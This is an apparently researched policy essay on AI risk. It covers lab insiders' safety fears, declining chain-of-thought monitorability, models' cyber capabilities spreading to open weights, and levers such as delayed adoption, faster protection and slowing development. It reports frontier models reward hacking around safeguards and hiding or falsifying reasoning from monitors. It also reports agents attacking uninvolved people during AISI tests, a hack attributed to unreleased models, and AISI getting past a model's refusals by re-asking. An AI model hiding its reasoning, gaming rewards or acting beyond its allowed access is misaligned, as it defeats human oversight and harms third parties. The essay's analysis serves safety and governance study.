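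*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

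The sources raised two main concerns. Companies reward models in training for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around a safeguard. The most advanced models had also hidden their reasoning from the people who monitor them or written a misleading version of it.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

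Mills' sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of the two companies' staff. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But OpenAI has publicly conceded part of their case. It wrote in September that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement and still keeps to human aims.

If a company kept a model internal, outsiders couldn't misuse it unless someone stole it. But the model could still act through the company's own computers. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models.

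### Monitors that are losing their evidence

Because developers can't guarantee that an agent will behave as intended, they often use a second AI model to watch it. The monitor reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which the agent works through a problem. If the agent writes that it plans to delete a log file to hide a mistake, the monitor can block the command before it runs.

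AISI tests how well monitoring works before companies release their models. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) finds that several properties that monitors depend on are weakening. AISI researchers predicted some of this in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which was based partly on 25 expert interviews. Some properties have weakened faster than they expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

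OpenAI researchers reached a similar conclusion in November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) measures how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves a monitor nothing to read. It also measures how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought, since a model with more control could leave out whatever would give it away. Better initial training and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that Mills' sources worry about, could increase control over written reasoning, as could training on text from other models. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

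A small decline in monitoring can matter when a company runs many agents. Suppose a company's agents attempt ten harmful actions a day. A monitor that misses 1 percent of them lets one through every ten days, while a monitor that misses 20 percent lets two through every day. If the company also doubles its use of agents, the weaker monitor lets four through every day.

Faster uptake of monitoring would help organisations that run agents with no monitor, but the protection might not last. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring methods are new and researchers do not understand their limits well. For example, a bank might spend two years installing a monitor that reads agents' chains of thought, and by then the chains might no longer be informative.

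### Known safeguards and missing ones

One way to tell whether adoption or discovery is holding back protection is to imagine an organisation with all the staff, money and authority it wants. The problem is adoption if that organisation could put the safeguard in place within a few months, and discovery if it would first have to start a research programme with an uncertain result.

AISI's own tests provide an example of a known safeguard left unused. In 2026 it gave AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation to give them the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute responded by pausing its riskiest cyber tests, tightening the limits on internet access, monitoring tests as they ran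 and reconsidering how it designed them. AISI announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its testing. Security engineers knew about restricted networks and live monitoring long before this incident, so adopting them earlier could have reduced or prevented the harm.

OpenAI responded similarly to the Hugging Face incident, strengthening the barriers around its research systems and monitoring more of them. If a specialist AI institute and one of the richest AI companies both added such protections only after an incident, less expert organisations probably have many gaps too.

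Nobody has invented a dependable way to confirm that a model more capable than its overseers isn't deceiving them. One researcher told Mills that such models would be able to trick people, and that many current safety methods would then stop working. OpenAI has written that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without robust ways to align and control them, and that this requires more technical work. Even if a government required companies to use a dependable method, they would have none to use. Doctors were in a similar position in March 2020, when no drug had been proven to treat COVID-19.

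Many safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitors, work to some extent now, so companies can adopt them while researchers look for something better. Operators will discover some of the ways the monitors fail by running them. AI may speed up the search for better safeguards. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, but warns that safety may not keep pace with capability.

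### The reply from those who stress diffusion

A person who expects slow diffusion can accept most of these facts and still argue that institutions determine how much danger results. Even an unreleased model has an effect only after someone connects it to computers, gives it permissions and assigns it work. Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument relies on such limits and on monitoring.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a broader version of this argument. He criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes power from people while society offers no serious opposition. He borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Protest, politics and the way people interpret AI could slow or redirect its use. Jedlička doesn't find this wholly reassuring, because he thinks the mere expectation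 of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict.

His argument is more convincing for a technology that spreads in public than for one inside a laboratory. Voters and unions can oppose an AI system that decides benefits claims, but not a model they haven't heard of. Inside a company, a few executives decide under pressure from competitors, and some of Mills' sources fear the executives will choose profit over safety.

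The decline in monitoring also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case, but only in part. An agent without internet access can't attack an outside website directly, even if no one can read its reasoning. Such limits become harder to keep as companies give agents more work that requires access, and a very capable agent might find a way around them.

Making laboratories legally liable for damage done by their unreleased models could give them a stronger reason to spend money on containment before an accident happens. But a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Victims would also have to show what caused the harm, which is harder if the model acted inside private systems and hid its reasoning.

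Laboratories, too, can absorb only so much AI work. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. It also reports that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September needed at least one human intervention. If a researcher needs an hour to check each agent-day of work, the August ratio of 3.1 agent-days per human workday means about three hours of checking a day. At eight agent-days, checking would fill an eight-hour day. The company would then have to limit the agents, hire more people, check less or let AI do more of the checking. A laboratory in a race has reason to prefer the last two, which take the least time but reduce human oversight.

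## Faster uptake, slower release or more time to prepare

A laboratory whose AI agents produce more work than its staff can check has to slow the agents down or speed up the checking. Governments and companies have similar choices when AI advances faster than institutions can adapt. They can delay risky uses, hold back a dangerous capability while others prepare, or put protections in place sooner. Some people also want to slow the development of AI itself.

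### Slower risky use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might prove dangerous. In their economic model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. At first nobody knows whether the new technology has disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster comes at an unpredictable time and damages every sector that uses the technology, and some of those sectors can't switch back. One of their examples is secondary schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

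Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. In the paper's example, society starts with a 20 percent probability that the danger exists, and a real danger would take 20 years on average to become apparent. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8 percent. The sectors with the least potential for damage should therefore adopt first, and the others should follow as the danger looks less likely.

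In simplified form, a sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that the danger exists, λ is the yearly rate at which the danger, if it exists, becomes apparent, η is the probability that the sector can't switch back, and L is its long-run loss if it can't.

L is larger when the technology improves faster, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage. To find the present value of damage that grows every year, they divide the first year's net damage by ρ − g. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value next year's output than this year's, and g is the technology's growth rate. With ρ at 4 percent, raising g from 2.6 to 3.8 percent shrinks the divisor from 1.4 to 0.2 percent, so the same initial damage counts seven times as much. Full adoption should then take almost 60 years instead of about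 40. The faster-growing technology would also produce more output, but most of it comes so far in the future that a short delay loses little. The effect is this large only because the growth rate is so close to the discount rate.

A two-period example shows the same reasoning. Suppose an AI system would save a group of hospitals $10 million in the first period. It has a 20 percent chance of having a serious fault, which would be discovered at the start of the second period whether or not the hospitals use it. If they have adopted it by then, there is a 50 percent chance that they can't remove it, in which case a faulty system would cost them $60 million at today's level of capability. Savings and damage both grow in proportion to capability.

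| $ million | Capability grows by half | Capability triples |
|---|---|---|
| First-period savings from adopting now | 10 | 10 |
| Expected second-period savings (80% chance of no fault) | 12 | 24 |
| Expected damage (10% chance of being stuck with a fault) | 9 | 18 |
| Total if the hospitals adopt now | 13 | 16 |
| Total if they wait | 12 | 24 |

Waiting costs $10 million in both cases, because that is all today's system can save. The damage that waiting avoids depends on how powerful the system will be later, so the hospitals should adopt the slowly improving system now and wait to adopt the quickly improving one.

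This result holds only if the damage is large compared with the benefits. If a fault cost $20 million instead of $60 million, the hospitals should adopt now in both cases. Acemoglu and Lensman find that when damage is small, faster improvement calls for faster adoption. The result also holds only if some adoption is irreversible, since hospitals that could always remove a faulty system would risk much less by trying it.

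The model's assumption that people find out about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology is harder to defend. As Collingridge argued, people often learn what a technology does by adopting it. If the fault appears only in use and every hospital waits, they will face the same uncertainty later with a more powerful system. A trial in a tenth of the hospitals would do much better. If it reliably revealed the fault, the expected total in the fast case would be 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 24, or $23.2 million, almost as much as if the information were free. Acemoglu and Lensman leave such experiments to future work, and acknowledge that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

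Private firms will tend to adopt too early, because other people bear part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this, but a single rate for all sectors can't change the order in which they adopt. A social media company might profit from AI-made disinformation that harms democracy, so it would adopt early even though its sector should be among the last. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until people know more.

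Delay can also cause deaths. If a diagnostic system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, delaying it by two years would result in 2,000 deaths. The delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more deaths than that on average, for example by removing a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would kill 300,000 people. In the model, larger gains later can make up for losses now, but a patient who dies during the delay doesn't share in those gains. The paper's figures of 40 and 60 years are also based on guesses. Its 20 percent starting probability is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The model supports delaying a few high-damage uses better than it supports any particular length of delay.

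### How a capability spreads

Taxes and bans on use do little to stop a criminal who ignores them. How long a dangerous capability stays with a few responsible organisations matters more for limiting misuse.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys for machine learning doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. Together, those trends would cut the cost of training a model to a given level by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $28 million a year later and $2 million after three years. Language models may follow a different path, but in 2022 a company claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, which is fairly close to this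 rate.

Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvements have a performance effect, because a company that keeps spending $100 million gets a better model each year. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first and to stay ahead as those capabilities spread. They can use their lead to build defences, such as tools that find software flaws before weaker models can. This lead helps less where attack is much easier than defence. For example, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

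The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, or preparation window. Toner (2025) argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can't keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, out of terrorists' hands forever. In her analogy, if a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, the authorities would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

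Toner suggests that developers could allow more time to prepare by delaying wide release and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. She would use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many pathogens, and help operators of power grids and water systems improve their security. She offers these ideas as sketches, since she isn't an expert in biosecurity or infrastructure security.

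She also doubts this would be enough if several threats arrived within a few years, and she doesn't expect it to work against AI systems that escape human control. The time to prepare can end without warning if someone finds a technique that makes already released models much better at hacking.

### The window after Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking skills. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company's latest public model had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, while Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands.

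A closed competitor came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks to attack. One range requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10.

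Open-weight models, which their developers can't monitor or withdraw, took longer to catch up. NIST reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading US models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to publish its weights on 4 November (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found it about as capable on three new ranges as Anthropic's June 2026 model, making it the first open-weight model to reach that level.

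The window therefore lasted about seven months, if Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. An open model may have matched the older Preview slightly earlier. In April, the online post *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible* asked whether open models were really six to nine months behind, a range that includes seven months.

Mythos Preview's lead was shorter than one might have expected. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put it about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because AISI and Epoch measure capability differently, but it suggests that a big jump by the leader doesn't guarantee a long time to prepare.

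Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that people use only models they can train themselves. Once a well-funded company publishes its weights, others pay only to run the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that a long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, so it won't run on a home computer, but a gang could rent the necessary servers.

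Large software companies used the window well. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Open-source maintainers fared much worse, and most of the flaws Anthropic reported to them were still unfixed two days before Moonshot's planned publication date.

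Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* is sceptical of alarm about open models, noting that earlier fears about AI disinformation faded. It asks how much people could fix during months of private access, and what would never get fixed. Judging by the months since April, companies with their own engineers could fix a lot, but unsupported old equipment may never be fixed. It is too early to say how much harm will follow, because the weights have been public for only about a month.

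Restricted release can also delay defenders. A small hospital outside Anthropic's group of partners had to wait for its suppliers' patches. The leaders still have an advantage they can share. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. That gives defenders another period to prepare, which may last only until mid-2027 if the recent lag holds.

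### Faster protection

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Developers and regulators can act on the first two stages by changing what AI can do or who can get it. Adaptation covers the other three, reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

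Bernardi and colleagues call the three kinds of adaptation avoidance, defence and remedy. A company can avoid some attacks by deceptive email by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by warning staff about suspicious messages and letting only a few employees open sensitive files. To limit the damage from a theft, it can keep some false documents on its servers so that the thief doesn't know which to trust. Remedies for attacks on a power grid include spare equipment, repair plans and compensation.

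A researcher could use this framework as a measure by holding AI capability fixed and estimating how much harm each protection prevents. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs $2 million, for an expected annual loss of $10 million. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate or the cost per success would reduce the loss to $5 million, and halving all three would reduce it to $1.25 million. Attackers may respond by trying more often, so the real gain could be smaller. Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as a way to identify possible protections and don't estimate how well any of them works.

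*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) groups indicators intended to measure how well prepared a whole country is under three headings.

- Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- Coping capacity is the ability to respond immediately. Indicators include the number of security professionals, how quickly organisations install patches and the size of medical stockpiles.
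- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more specialists and screening purchases of synthetic DNA.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. They found possible improvements, including better medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity, but did not calculate an overall score. They had no standard for how much preparation is enough, and much of the data was outdated or only ranked countries against each other. Some indicators are weak substitutes for what they are meant to measure. For example, the number of GitHub users in a country shows how many people write software, but not how many could restore a hospital's network after an attack. Patch installation is a better measure because it records protection that is already in use.

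Fewer people oppose speeding up protection than oppose slowing down AI, but faster protection has drawbacks. It requires work from maintainers and technicians, hurried updates can cause outages, and Vaintrob warns that hasty government adoption of AI could accelerate arms races.

### Protective technology first

A government can't speed up adoption of a protection that nobody has invented. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential development, the policy of advancing protective technology ahead of dangerous technology. Suppose AI will let novices make a new pathogen in two years, while a vaccine that works against many pathogens is three years away. Finishing the vaccine a year sooner would close the gap as effectively as delaying the AI by a year, without holding back the AI's other uses.

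The policy is hardest to apply where one capability serves both purposes. For example, a model that finds software flaws for a maintainer can also find them for an attacker. Developers can still give defenders access first, or remove some dangerous training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before publishing the model's weights. AISI still found the model comparable to Mythos 5, so the cut apparently left most of the hacking skill in place, and general programming ability may be enough to supply it.

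Funders also have to predict which research will be protective. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans models a choice between two lines of research whose harms are uncertain, and finds that making developers liable for harm often works better than restricting research in advance. He even finds a motive to put more resources into the harmful technology, the opposite of what differential development recommends. But liability is weak against disasters whose damages a company couldn't pay. Differential development is easiest to justify for technologies that are hard to misuse, such as protective equipment, better ventilation and secure programming languages.

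### Slowing capability itself

Restricting release doesn't help with models that their own developers can't control. Slower capability growth would give researchers more time to find the missing safeguards and help organisations whose protections take a long time to install. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. During a 14-month project to replace a hospital's network equipment, capability would grow a little over threefold if it doubled every eight months, and eightfold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

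Critics reply that a company or country that slows down alone will be overtaken. The best open-weight models are only about half a year behind, so a long pause by the leading US developers could let developers who publish their weights take the lead. Defenders would then lose their early access to stronger models. This is a good argument against a long pause by one side, but a weaker one against an agreement covering all the leading developers or a short delay to fix a known fault.

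Such an agreement would need enforcement. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that limiting nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, an international inspectorate and even military confrontation. Those limits were somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. Not all AI depends on an ingredient that scarce, but Toner notes that training the most advanced models may take hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors could spot computing centres of that size far more easily than eight chips in a basement. A limit on the most advanced training is therefore more practical than a permanent ban on the spread of an existing capability, though better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit.

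Extra time can also go unused. At the pace open-source maintainers had kept since May, six more months would have cleared only about a seventh of their backlog of Anthropic's reports, even if no new ones had arrived. A pause would have helped them much more if someone had also paid for additional maintainers. Some problems in controlling AI may appear only in more capable models, which researchers couldn't study during a pause. Computing power could also build up during a pause and speed up progress afterward.

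*Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating transformative AI, recommends that governments start building the capacity to govern AI now, because they risk acting either too early or too late. Inspectors, testing laboratories and emergency plans would be useful whether or not governments later decide to slow AI down. They would also make governments more likely to use any extra time well.

### Who bears the cost

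The people who choose a policy often don't bear the consequences. Anthropic decides how many flaws to report, for example, but volunteers fix them in their evenings. Regulators who delay a medical system are unlikely to meet the patients it would have saved. Public money can compensate maintainers and small hospitals, but not a patient who dies waiting for treatment.

| Lever | Delay it can affect | Where it does little | Who bears the cost |
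|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying high-damage uses | Gives people longer to learn about harms before they depend on a system | Criminal use, models inside laboratories | Patients and customers who would have benefited, firms that lose sales |
| Restricting release | Lengthens the time before attackers get a capability | Models that others publish, models their developers can't control | Defenders and researchers without access, the developer |
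| Forecasting capabilities earlier | Starts preparation sooner | Sudden jumps in capability | Developers and governments that pay for tests, organisations that respond to false alarms |
| Speeding up protection | Shortens the time to repair, install and respond | Dangers with no known safeguard | Maintainers, technicians, taxpayers, users hit by faulty updates |
| Developing protective technology first | Shortens the wait for a missing safeguard | Safeguards that exist but that nobody installs | Research funders, fields that lose funding |
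| Slowing capability development | Gives both researchers and institutions more time | Capabilities that have already spread | Everyone who would gain from better AI, and most of all the companies and countries that comply |
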